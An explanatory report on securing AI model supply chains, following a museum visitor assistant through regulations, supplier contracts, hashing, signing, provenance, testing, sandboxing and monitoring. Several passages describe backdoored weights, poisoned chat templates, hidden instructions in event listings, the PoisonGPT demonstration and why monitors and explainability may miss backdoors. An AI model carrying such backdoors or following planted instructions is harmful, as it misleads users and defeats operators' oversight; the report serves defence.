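ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Those deadlines did not apply to companies. Companies have no general legal duty to follow the standard, but a customer can require it by contract. A company that claims to meet the standard must follow the provisions worded as requirements.

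Most of the duties fall on developers, who create or adapt AI systems, on system operators, and on data custodians, who control the data a system needs. The museum has all three roles, because it assembled its assistant, runs it and supplies the opening hours. The standard is not meant for academics who build AI systems only for research.

Before using an outside component, an operator must assess its AI-specific risks and carry out due diligence on it. An operator that works with an outside provider must also check the provider, and should make sure that the provider follows the standard. If another organisation is responsible for a security risk in the operator's systems, the operator should get assurance that the organisation can manage that risk. Contracts with cloud companies should support the standard's requirements, such as those on access control and recovery plans.

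The standard therefore requires operators to do their own checks, but mostly only recommends that suppliers cooperate. This is realistic, since a museum cannot make a large model supplier answer its questions. But an operator could apparently meet the standard even if its supplier refused to answer any questions, as long as the operator had assessed the risk and could justify its choice.

Suppliers have firmer duties if they claim to meet the standard themselves. They must test the security of their models before release, publish hashes for any model files they share, and record where they got public training data. If a supplier can prove that it meets the standard, the operator can skip many separate questions.

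### Poorly documented components

ETSI allows operators to use a poorly documented or poorly secured component if they justify the decision in writing, for example because nobody else supplies one. They must also assess the component's risks, add controls and share the documentation with users.

Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by DSIT, applies the British version of these rules to imaginary organisations. One builds a chatbot on a poorly documented API because the API handles many languages better than the alternatives. The organisation supports its decision with benchmark results, tests the API with hostile inputs, limits the rate of requests and monitors the chatbot for odd behaviour. It also gives users a summary of the risks and explains how to report problems.

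Another company finds a fraud-detection model on a public hub. The model raises fewer false alarms than any other, but it has no documentation and its developer cannot provide any. The company records how the model compares with others, scans the file, tries the model on low-risk cases first, and hires former members of the development team to help test it.

Both organisations had other suppliers to choose from and preferred the component that performed better. If better performance is enough justification, the rule will rarely stop anyone from using a component. It still requires somebody to record the reasons and the risks, so a colleague can check a year later whether the reasons still hold. But good benchmark results don't justify trusting the weights, because a model with a backdoor can do just as well on ordinary tests.

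### Questions for a supplier

In March 2026 New Zealand NCSC and agencies from Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US published an expanded version of their joint guidance. It contains ten key questions for organisations that build or buy AI systems:

- Where does the training data come from, and how do you know that it is accurate and unbiased?
- How do you know that nobody has tampered with the data?
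- How do you limit the damage if the training data leaks?
- How do you check that a saved model file is safe?
- How do you know that nobody has maliciously altered the model?
- How do you check that the model contains no hidden malware?
- How does the model cope with unusual inputs?
- How do you keep libraries from introducing weaknesses?
- How do you limit the ways to attack the hardware and infrastructure?
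- How do you protect yourself against the poor security of your own suppliers?

Most of these questions ask how the supplier does something, so "yes" will not answer them, but a vague reply can still sound reassuring. If the museum asks how a supplier checks its model files, "we scan everything" is a weak answer because scanners miss many attacks. The supplier would give a better answer by naming the scanner and the file format, providing the hash of the current version and saying who can replace that version. Nobody can fully answer the question about malicious changes to the weights, so a supplier that claims certainty deserves less trust than one that explains what it has tested.

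The guidance also advises organisations to ask for an SBOM and an AIBOM, machine-readable lists of the parts of a piece of software and an AI system, respectively. The questions leave out some practical matters that are important to customers of hosted models, such as how long the supplier will keep a version running.

### Contract terms

A supplier's practices can change after it answers questions about them, but a contract can commit the supplier to maintaining them. The joint guidance suggests terms that restrict training on the customer's data, fix where the data is stored, grant audit rights, set continuity requirements and divide responsibility for security. It also advises operators to ensure that suppliers report vulnerabilities and incidents when they discover them.

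The museum could ask the supplier of its translation model for these terms:

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Security duties | The supplier fixes critical flaws within 48 hours and moderate ones within 14 days |
| Use of data | The supplier does not train on visitors' questions, deletes them after 30 days and stores them only in named countries |
| Audit rights | The supplier provides an independent audit report every year, and the museum can have an auditor investigate after a serious incident |
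| Continuity | The supplier gives three months' notice before it retires a model version, and the museum can leave without penalty if the supplier changes owner |
| Incident notice | The supplier tells a named person at the museum about any incident that may affect it, within a fixed number of hours |

Sotiropoulos suggests these repair times for an operator's own third-party libraries. The other numbers are examples that the museum should adjust to its needs. For instance, testing a replacement model takes the museum six weeks, so three months' notice leaves some time to find one.

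The museum should ask what a supplier's audit report covers before accepting it as evidence. A report on locked doors and staff passwords would not show whether the supplier can replace a model without approval or send some requests to a cheaper one.

SCL AI Group's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) includes specimen clauses that operators can use as a starting point, covering cybersecurity, corrective action and the duty to inform, among other topics. Some of the obligations have a short form. The collection predates the 2026 changes to the AI Act, so a lawyer would need to update it.

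Even with a good contract, a customer may recover little of a loss. Suppose the supplier limits its liability to one year's fees. The museum pays about $60 a month for translation, so it could recover at most $720. If the supplier's fault let a thief steal the museum's API key and run up a bill of $8,640 over a weekend, the museum would have to pay the other $7,920. A spending limit on the account would protect the museum better, and it can set one without the supplier's agreement.

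### Whether buyers can win these terms

In Sotiropoulos's chatbot scenario, the operator asks its model supplier to put several requirements in the contract, and the supplier refuses. The operator switches to another supplier, whose terms ban training on customers' data and cover encryption, keeping customers' data separate, how long the supplier stores data and how much it logs. Elsewhere in the guide, the chatbot's recovery plan includes a second supplier, already connected, or a model on the operator's own computers. An operator with such a backup can refuse bad terms more easily because it can leave a supplier without shutting down its service.

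However, the scenario is invented, and there is little public evidence on how often real buyers win such terms from large model suppliers. The small survey by Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre suggests that some buyers leave a supplier over trust or compliance problems, but it does not show that they get better terms from the next one.

Being a large customer does not guarantee agreement either. The Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on how the US military was allowed to use Anthropic's models, and the dispute went to court.

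A small customer has much less to bargain with. If a supplier's lawyer spent three hours on the museum's requests at $200 an hour, answering them would cost $600, which is what the museum pays in ten months. The supplier would also have to keep track of a special contract for one customer. It could reasonably refuse the requests even if it already did everything the museum wanted.

Small operators are therefore usually better off choosing between published terms than negotiating. They can compare suppliers' business plans, which may have stricter data rules than the free versions, or buy the model through a cloud company they already have a contract with. Museums could also negotiate as a group, since a contract for 200 of them would justify a lawyer's time. If no supplier offers an essential term, the operator can send the model less data, give it less authority or not use it.

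### Open-source models with no contracting party

The museum's small language model comes from a hub, under a licence that lets anyone use it. Such licences usually disclaim any warranty. The developer may be a company, a university group or one person using a pseudonym, and has probably never heard of the museum.

One solution is to pay another company to take responsibility, such as a cloud company that hosts the model under its usual contract or a specialist that sells support for it. One of Sotiropoulos's imaginary organisations plans to release its model for free and charge for support. But a support contract doesn't show how the original developer trained the model, and the support company may know no more about that than the museum does.

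Otherwise, the operator has to do the work it would have expected of a supplier. Sotiropoulos suggests storing approved models in an internal repository, using only those models, and setting up alerts for changes and security notices. The operator also needs a named person to read the alerts and decide when to replace the model. For a tool maintained by volunteers, this may be fairer than sending them a long questionnaire, because they owe the museum nothing and may not answer.

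### General-purpose models under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, unlike ETSI's standard, is binding. Since August 2025 it has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the current text of these duties. Providers must prepare documentation for anyone who intends to build an AI system on the model. This documentation must explain the model's abilities and limits well enough for builders to meet their own legal duties, while protecting the provider's trade secrets. Providers must also publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

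artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents of the documentation, starting with a general description of the model. Operators that build on a large commercial model should therefore ask for this documentation before they write questions of their own.

If a provider releases a model under a free licence and publishes its weights, architecture and instructions for use, it does not have to supply the documentation, but it still has to publish the summary of its training content. The exemption does not apply to general-purpose models with systemic risks, a category for the most powerful models.

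An operator that fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026).

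### Component suppliers under the EU AI Act

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications. The European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or other component for it. In the Act, "provider" means whoever develops the system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

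These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation of 8 July 2026, which EUR-Lex (2026) lists as in force, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and added AI models to the components that Article 25 names. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

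One reason for the delay is a lack of harmonised standards. The law presumes that a company following such a standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management for AI providers. Following ETSI's security standard is good practice, but it does not create this presumption.

Article 25 also seems hard to apply to long supply chains. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of an AI agent that calls an outside web service while it works. The service's owner may not know that the agent is part of a high-risk system, and the system's provider may not know every service the agent will call, so they can hardly sign an agreement in advance.

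Schnurr proposes that each company deal only with its direct suppliers. If a hospital's provider buys an AI system from a company that uses another company's model, the provider would ask the first company for information, and the first company would get what it needed from the second. This would require far fewer contracts, but one uncooperative company could cut the provider off from everyone further up the chain. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25 includes almost nothing about duties between the companies further up.

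Schnurr also thinks component suppliers should be able to rule out high-risk uses in their terms. The Act already allows this for the maker of an ordinary AI system that someone else turns into a high-risk one. Unless the maker has clearly ruled out such a change, it has to provide technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing.

There is a good case for letting component suppliers also exclude high-risk uses. Without that right, makers of ordinary web services might have to prepare for medical or employment rules they never meant to deal with, and some might withdraw useful products. But if every major model supplier added the exclusion, companies that build high-risk systems would struggle to find a model. Schnurr would not let a supplier rely on the exclusion if it had marketed its product for high-risk uses or knowingly accepted them. Apple,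 Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series the paper appeared in, although Schnurr alone is responsible for its conclusions.

Article 25 exempts free, open-source components from the written agreement unless they are general-purpose models. A company that built a high-risk system on a free, open-source general-purpose model might therefore need an agreement with a developer it had never contacted. Under Schnurr's reading, the developer would owe the company nothing, because it has no contract about that system. The company would still have to meet its own duties with whatever information it could find.

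The AI Act is little help to the museum. A visitor assistant that gives opening hours is not normally high-risk, so Article 25 would not apply. The small language model is probably exempt from the documentation duty because it is open source, and a model that only translates may not count as general-purpose.

### Products under the Cyber Resilience Act

Another binding EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, covers hardware and software products sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must check that third-party components, including free open-source ones, do not make the product insecure. They must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and report any flaw they find in a component to whoever maintains it.

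Manufacturers have to keep an SBOM, but they do not have to publish it, and it only needs to cover the product's top-level dependencies. An SBOM that met only the legal minimum could omit transitive packages, such as the malicious LiteLLM release that reached FutureSearch, so buyers should ask for a full list of dependencies.

The duty to report exploited flaws and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. Volunteers who publish code non-commercially are generally exempt, while organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties.

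The law will cover the makers of the museum's server and its system software. It will probably not cover the translation model, which the museum uses as an online service rather than buying as a product. If the museum put its assistant into handheld guides and sold them to other museums, it would become a manufacturer and have to check every component itself.

### Outside auditors in the United States

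On 29 September 2026, several American companies made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, so the accord is not limited to machines more capable than people.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire their auditors a month before the standards are settled.

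Outside audits could help small customers a great deal, since one auditor can examine a supplier on behalf of thousands of museums that could not do so themselves. But customers benefit directly only if they can see the results, so they should ask for at least a summary. An audit of a company's safety controls may miss things that matter to a particular customer, such as how long the company stores translated questions. None of the six companies develops the museum's gateway library or calendar tool.

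| Rule | Status | Applies to | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Voluntary | Developers, operators and data custodians that adopt it | National publication by 30 September 2026 |
| Eight-country guidance | Voluntary | Organisations that build or use AI | Updated March 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Binding | Providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
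| AI Act, Article 25 | Binding | Providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binding | Manufacturers of digital products | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies that signed it | Auditors by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |

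### Chinese open-weight models

Some objections are to the supplier itself, however well it answers questions about security. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). The chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that companies would need years to remove the models later. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

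The chairmen's technical argument is reasonable because a buyer cannot reliably find a hidden backdoor by examining a model's weights. A developer under pressure from its government could plant one during training. An operator that builds many products on one family of models may also come to depend on the models' developer for future versions.

However, the companies use these models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and work well, and a ban would take away those benefits. Using a model hosted in China would also expose an operator's data to the developer and its users to unannounced changes, while running a downloaded copy avoids both risks. A rule that treated the two arrangements alike would ignore most of the difference in risk.

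Backdoors are also hard to find in models that are not Chinese. An American model could contain one, and anyone can fine-tune a Chinese model, add a backdoor and upload it under another name. A developer's nationality may affect how likely the developer is to plant a backdoor, but it does not show whether a particular file contains one.

Enforcing a ban would require better records of models' ancestry than many operators have. Mislabelled models would also be a problem. Two resellers seem to have sold GLM-4-9B, a Chinese model, as "GPT-5", and a federal contractor that bought access from such a reseller could break the ban without knowing it.

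Barring the models from the most sensitive systems is easier to defend than a general ban, because a rare failure in those systems could do great harm. For a museum's visitor assistant, what the model is allowed to do and how well it answers matter more than where its developer is based.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon has designated an American supplier, Anthropic, as a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions.

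In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one supply chain risk designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Both rulings can stand because the designations rest on different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

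The government's concern has a technical basis, because a supplier that controls a hosted model can change how the model behaves or withdraw it. An army may not want to depend on a company that objects to some of the army's operations. A customer also has good reason to settle such disagreements before building a system around the model.

But any supplier of a hosted model has this kind of influence, so the argument does not explain why Anthropic is a greater risk than its competitors. The government could say that Anthropic differs because it has said it wants to limit certain uses. To Anthropic's supporters, the designation then looks like punishment for requesting contract terms. If a government can label a supplier a security risk for this reason, other suppliers may hesitate to propose restrictions, including ones that protect the public.

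An operator that sells to the Pentagon may have to stop using a model because of such a ruling, even if the model has not changed. It should therefore keep a list of the products that depend on each supplier, test a replacement in advance, and make sure its contract lets it leave if a legal order prevents it from using the service.

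## How should a component be analysed before use and restricted afterwards?

Laws and contracts leave operators with much of the checking, especially when a component has no accountable supplier. The museum's small language model comes from a hub under an open licence, so the museum has to do this work itself. Before using the model, it must decide what the model is for, consider what could go wrong, check where the files came from, test them on an isolated computer and approve one exact version. It must then run that version with as little access as possible, monitor it and be ready to remove it.

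Checking a component before use finds only the problems that somebody looks for. Restricting what it can do afterwards limits the damage from any problems the checks missed, which is important for models because no test can rule out a backdoor.

### Purpose and threats

The proposal can fit on one page. The model will write short answers in English to visitors' questions, using facts that the museum supplies each day. It needs access to the question and the facts, but not to the internet, any keys or any other files. Most of the later restrictions follow from this description. Anyone who wants the model to sell tickets as well has to write a new proposal.

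Writing down a component's purpose can also reduce what it has to do. For example, a model may get a closing time wrong, so an ordinary program could copy the day's hours from a table into the reply while the model writes only the surrounding sentences.

Threat modelling means listing the ways a system could fail or be attacked, ideally before anyone depends on it. The museum draws a diagram of the assistant's parts and marks every point where something arrives from outside. At each point, it asks what a hostile sender could do and what could go wrong by accident. It then chooses a response to each threat or records that it accepts the risk.

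| Threat | Possible result | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| The model file contains code that runs on loading | A thief copies the cloud keys | A weights-only format, and no keys within reach |
| Someone replaces the file on the hub | The museum installs a model it has not tested | A pinned hash and a signature |
| The weights contain a backdoor | The model gives false or abusive answers after a trigger | Few permissions, and checks on answers |
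| An event listing contains hidden instructions | The model recommends a fraudulent website | A list of approved links |
| The model makes an ordinary mistake | A wheelchair user goes to a lift that is out of order | Tests with the museum's own questions |

An ordinary mistake is by far the most likely of these, although it involves no attacker. Someone could probably produce such a table in an afternoon for a component this simple. NCSC New Zealand advises organisations to repeat their assessments over time because new connections bring new threats.

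### Hashes

A matching hash proves that two files are identical. If the developer publishes a hash, the museum can check that nobody altered the file on its way from the hub. NCSC New Zealand points out that this check cannot detect changes made before publication.

A hash on the same web page as the file gives little protection, because someone who controls the page can replace both. Hubs do have break-ins. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own pre-release models caused a security incident at Hugging Face in July. The museum should therefore get the hash from a second place, such as the developer's own website. If there is none, it can record the hash of the file it tests. That does not prove the first download was genuine, but it lets the museum check that every later copy is the same.

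Checking a hash adds very little time if the hash is calculated during the download. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, measured the added time on KServe, an open-source platform for running models. Calculating the hash during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time of a 140 GB file. Calculating it afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read the whole file from disk again. With a 2 GB file, closer to the size of the museum's model, the separate check took about two seconds.

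Checking a component only at installation may not be enough. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, and recommends checking a model every time it is loaded. The paper found that hashing a model with 1.6 billion weights could take 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Its method runs on a graphics processor and was up to 269 times faster.

### Digital signatures

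To sign a file, a developer needs two matching keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to publish. A program calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but only the private key can produce a new signature. An attacker who takes over the hub can replace the file and its hash, but cannot sign the replacement in the developer's name.

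A model usually consists of several files, which can be signed together under the OpenSSF Model Signing specification. The signer lists the files with the hash of each, then signs the list (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*). Changing any listed file, whether it holds the weights or the chat template, breaks the signature. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), developers often sign only the weights or the packaged program, which lets an attacker change the templates and settings. Signing and checking the whole release prevents the attack in that paper.

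People lose private keys, leak them or let them expire. Sigstore, a free signing system, avoids permanent keys. The developer logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the signature to that account. It also records the signature in a public log, where developers can look for signatures they did not make. The OpenSSF specification works with Sigstore or with an organisation's own keys.

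A valid signature is useful only if the museum knows who should have signed. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers altered a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it to an address that looked legitimate. Google (2023) argued that signing makes such attacks detectable, because the altered model would either fail the signature check or carry a signature that identifies the attacker. Identifying the attacker may be harder than this suggests, since an attacker can sign with a throwaway account.

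Kliukovkin also describes how someone who controls the storage could supply an older, flawed version of the model, or a different model from the same developer, with a signature that is still valid. Pinning the hash as well as checking the signature prevents this. Neither measure helps if the attacker controls the developer's own release process, as in the October attack on LiteLLM.

### Provenance records

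A signed provenance record describes how a file was built. The usual framework is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google created and later gave to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record names the system that built the file and includes the build instructions, settings and hashes of the components used. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists only what is in the file, as Chaudhuri and colleagues explain.

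SLSA has levels so that organisations can improve gradually. The lowest level requires little more than a record of how a file was built, and higher levels make that record harder to forge. For the strongest protection, the build system must write the record itself while it builds the file, in an environment where nobody can interfere.

A user who required a record from the usual pipeline would have rejected LiteLLM's March release but accepted the October one. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that neither Sigstore nor SLSA records which site delivered a file.

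Chaudhuri and colleagues report that the higher levels are difficult to reach for models, because training takes a long time, uses a lot of computing power and is hard to isolate.

The record may also end before the file that people use is made. Many developers publish the original weights, and somebody else compresses them into a GGUF file that runs on a cheaper computer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about the compression for an outsider to repeat it and be sure of getting the same file.

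This makes NCSC New Zealand's advice to use reproducible builds harder to follow, but the obstacle is mostly poor record-keeping. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files and matched only one using the published information. After they supplied two missing details, about the precision of each block of weights and how the program rounded its sums, seven matched on a standard type of processor. The museum can avoid the problem by downloading the signed original and doing its own compression.

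### How many models are signed

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) found that few models on Hugging Face had signatures. Of 2.02 million changes to about 100,000 models in 2023, developers had signed only about 1,240, and 296 of those signatures were valid, or about one for every 6,800 changes. The count covers only models with at least five recorded changes. It also predates the OpenSSF specification, so the current rate may be higher.

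Some catalogues now do much better. NVIDIA signs every version of the models in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle has also adopted the specification, but neither helps an operator whose model is only on Hugging Face.

Signing rates are higher for ordinary software, but still not high. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on 9.65% of the changes that people submitted themselves in a set of popular projects. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public code changes, which were not limited to those people submitted themselves.

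Maven Central, a registry for Java packages, requires signatures. Developers signed 97.1% of the files they published there in 2023, but only 73% of those signatures were valid. Schorlemmer and colleagues found that registries' rules affected signing, while news of major attacks had no measurable effect. If that also holds for model hubs, a signature requirement from Hugging Face would increase signing more than further warnings would.

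Ease of use matters too. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, Hugging Face has long let developers sign with GPG keys, but few do, probably because managing the keys is tedious and signing slows uploads. Kliukovkin reports that operators still check signatures by hand when they deploy a model.

### Tests on an isolated computer

The museum first opens the model on a computer with no real keys, private data or internet connection. The museum also scans the model, uses a weights-only format and reads the chat template. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests recording which software functions the model calls during tests, so that the operator can spot unusual calls later. Malicious code may not run until after the test, so a clean result does not prove the model is safe.

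The museum then has to find out whether the model is good enough. It can start by repeating one of the developer's published tests. If the developer reports 85% and the museum gets 60%, the file may be damaged, or the template or settings may be wrong. A similar score does not prove that the museum has the right file. Liu and Tsai found a difference of only 0.06% between the scores of two compressed copies with different contents on a standard language test.

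A good score on the developer's test is not enough to approve the model. The developer probably tested the original weights with its own settings, while the museum will run a compressed copy with the museum's instructions. The tests also measure different abilities from those the museum needs, so a model that does well on school mathematics may still ignore a notice that the east lift is closed. Developers choose which results to publish, and test questions sometimes end up in training data.

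The museum could write 200 questions based on the emails and calls its front desk receives. Some should have no answer in the supplied facts, to test whether the model replies that it has no answer or invents one. Others should try to provoke abusive replies or contain hidden instructions. If the model answers 184 correctly, it scores 92%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The museum can compare this with how often its staff answer correctly.

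Questions about safety and access need a separate score. The model could answer all 60 of them correctly and still have a true error rate as high as 5%, because a model that fails one question in 20 has about a 5% chance of passing 60 in a row. The museum should also protect the test questions and answers from tampering. NCSC New Zealand warns that comparisons are worthless if somebody has corrupted the reference data.

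### Approving one version

If the model passes, the museum enters it in a register of approved versions, with the hashes of all its files, the test results, its purpose and the name of the person who approved it. A new version needs new tests and a new entry.

The server should refuse to start any model that is not in the register. Kliukovkin proposes this for KServe, along with a mode that only issues a warning, which helps operators introduce the checks gradually but stops no attacks. In the strict mode, a missing signature must count as a failure, because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. This also lets the attacker keep the assistant from starting, but visitors would then see the museum's plain page of opening hours rather than use a tampered model.

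Someone with access to the server could still change the files after the check. Making them read-only reduces this risk.

### Restrictions during use

No single restriction covers every threat in the museum's table.

| Restriction | At the museum | Attack it stops | Attack it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The model runs in a closed environment that contains only its own files | Code in the model file searches the server for cloud keys | A poisoned template makes the model give a false answer |
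| Least privilege | The assistant can read the calendar but not change it | A hidden instruction tells the model to cancel a tour | A hidden instruction tells the model to recommend a fraudulent website |
| Short-lived keys | The key for the translation model expires after an hour | A thief finds an old key in a backup | Malware on the server uses each new key as it arrives |
| Blocked outbound traffic | The server can contact only the translation supplier and the calendar tool | Malware tries to send keys to its author's computer | A malicious calendar tool receives the keys in an ordinary request |
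| Output checks | A program compares links and times with approved lists | A backdoor adds a link to a fake ticket shop | A backdoor makes the model describe a broken lift as working |
| Staged release | One visitor in 20 gets a new version first | An altered template adds a line of code to every answer | A backdoor waits for a secret phrase |

A sandbox confines malicious code but can't stop the model from giving false answers, because the model has to be able to send answers out. Code can also escape through a flaw in the sandbox software, so the museum should move the cloud keys to another computer to keep escaped code from stealing them.

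The small language model needs no network connection, so the museum can cut it off and let only the gateway library contact the permitted addresses. The museum should also exclude Hugging Face from those addresses and download models on a different computer, because the ARTEX agent's malware sent stolen passwords to a Hugging Face repository.

Short-lived keys reduce the cost of a theft. A thief who used the museum's translation key for a whole weekend could cost it $8,640, but only $144 if the key expired after an hour. Where a supplier offers only permanent keys, a spending limit has much the same effect.

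Output checks matter most when an answer triggers an action. Suppose the museum lets the assistant book tours. An ordinary program should reject any booking for a tour that does not exist or for more than ten people, and prompt the visitor to confirm the rest. The model should not check its own bookings, because an instruction that caused a false booking may also cause the model to approve it. A false booking that meets all the rules will still get through if the visitor confirms it without reading it.

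### Staged release and monitoring

If visitors ask 1,000 questions a day, releasing a new version to one visitor in 20 produces about 350 answers in the first week. If the new version gets 1% of answers wrong in some new way, there is a 97% chance that at least one of these errors will appear that week. Visitors would see three or four of them on average, compared with about 70 in a full release. Somebody has to read the answers to notice the errors, which would take about two hours at 20 seconds each.

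After full release, the museum repeats its tests on a schedule and monitors the system. NCSC New Zealand recommends watching inputs and outputs for anything unusual, including signs of a backdoor. This monitoring is better at catching abusive answers than a wrong closing time, which looks normal. Blocked connections are a clearer warning. The language model should never connect to the internet, so the museum should investigate even one attempt. The museum should delete visitors' logged questions after a short time, because they may identify people.

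### Removal

The museum should plan the model's removal before release and practise it once. The first step is to switch visitors to the previous approved version or the plain page. If the previous version has the same fault, only the plain page is safe.

Keeping the previous version on the server makes it quick to switch back. In Kliukovkin's tests, a model already stored on the machine was ready in about 12 seconds, whatever its size. If the machine had to download the model again, a 2 GB model took 30 seconds and a 140 GB model took about 41 minutes.

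Stored copies also make removal harder, because they survive a restart. After the switch, the museum has to delete the faulty model from the server, the test computer and any backups, and cancel every key the model's software could reach. It also has to find any adapters or fine-tuned models that depend on the faulty one. The register should list all of these so that none is missed. Attackers got into Grafana Labs through a single token that the company had forgotten to replace.

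### Comparing models, pruning and explainability

Three of the suggestions in the eight-country guidance have weaker support than the measures above. One is to run several models on the same problem and investigate when their answers differ. This can expose a faulty model, but answers often differ because of ordinary errors. If three models are each right 95% of the time and make mistakes independently, at least one will be wrong on 14% of questions, or about 140 a day at the museum. If a visitor triggered a backdoor once every 100 days, it would be one case among about 14,000 ordinary errors. Models derived from the same original model may also share the backdoor and give the same wrong answer. According to the guidance, the method may be impractical where the risk is low.

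The guidance says that pruning, compression and fine-tuning are effective ways to disrupt malicious changes, but that they often reduce performance. They may well damage malware hidden in the weights, but a sandbox already makes such malware much less dangerous. The evidence that they work against backdoors is poor. In experiments by Hughes and colleagues, pruning weakened some backdoors but also damaged the models. Pruning also changes the file, so the developer's signature no longer matches and the museum has to repeat its tests.

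Explainability methods show how a model reaches its answers. The guidance recommends diagrams, simpler models and models that report their reasoning, but notes that the field is still developing. A simpler model can suit a simple job. But a model's written reasoning comes from the same weights as its answer, so a backdoor could affect both. The reasoning may also not match what the model did, as GPT-4's answers about prime numbers showed in 2023. Classifiers that use a model's internal activity have done better in tests on known backdoors, but few small organisations could build one.

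### What a small organisation should do first

Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, advises organisations to begin by recording where each component came from, who made or changed it, and what data and code went into it. He also warns that security measures rarely work if developers cannot or will not use them. A full record is a poor place to start for a museum with one part-time developer, who could not find out most of the details. The record would help after something had gone wrong but would stop few attacks, whereas restrictions work even if nobody knows what is wrong with the component.

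A sensible order for the museum would be:

1. Move the cloud keys off the server and set spending limits on every account.
2. Choose a weights-only file, keep custom code switched off, pin the version, and record its source and hash.
3. Run the model in a sandbox with no internet connection.
4. Have an ordinary program supply the opening hours and check every link.
5. Test the model with the museum's own questions.
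6. Write down how to turn the assistant off, and try it once.

A developer could probably do all of this in a week or two, mostly with free software. If the model is signed, checking the signature is worth the few extra minutes it takes. Detailed provenance records and continuous monitoring can wait until the assistant has more authority.

The museum has fewer options with the hosted translation model because it has no model file to pin or isolate. It can still restrict the API key, limit spending, check links in the translations, test the model's answers and switch the service off.

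## What must suppliers, operators and users tell one another?

Even an operator that carefully tests and restricts a component depends on others to learn about flaws discovered later. The supplier has to announce the flaw, an operator such as a museum has to find out whether it uses the affected version, and visitors may need a warning. Sometimes a visitor is the first to notice a fault, and nobody can fix it until a report reaches the right organisation.

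A warning only helps an operator that knows what it runs, so the museum first needs an inventory.

### What SBOMs and AIBOMs list

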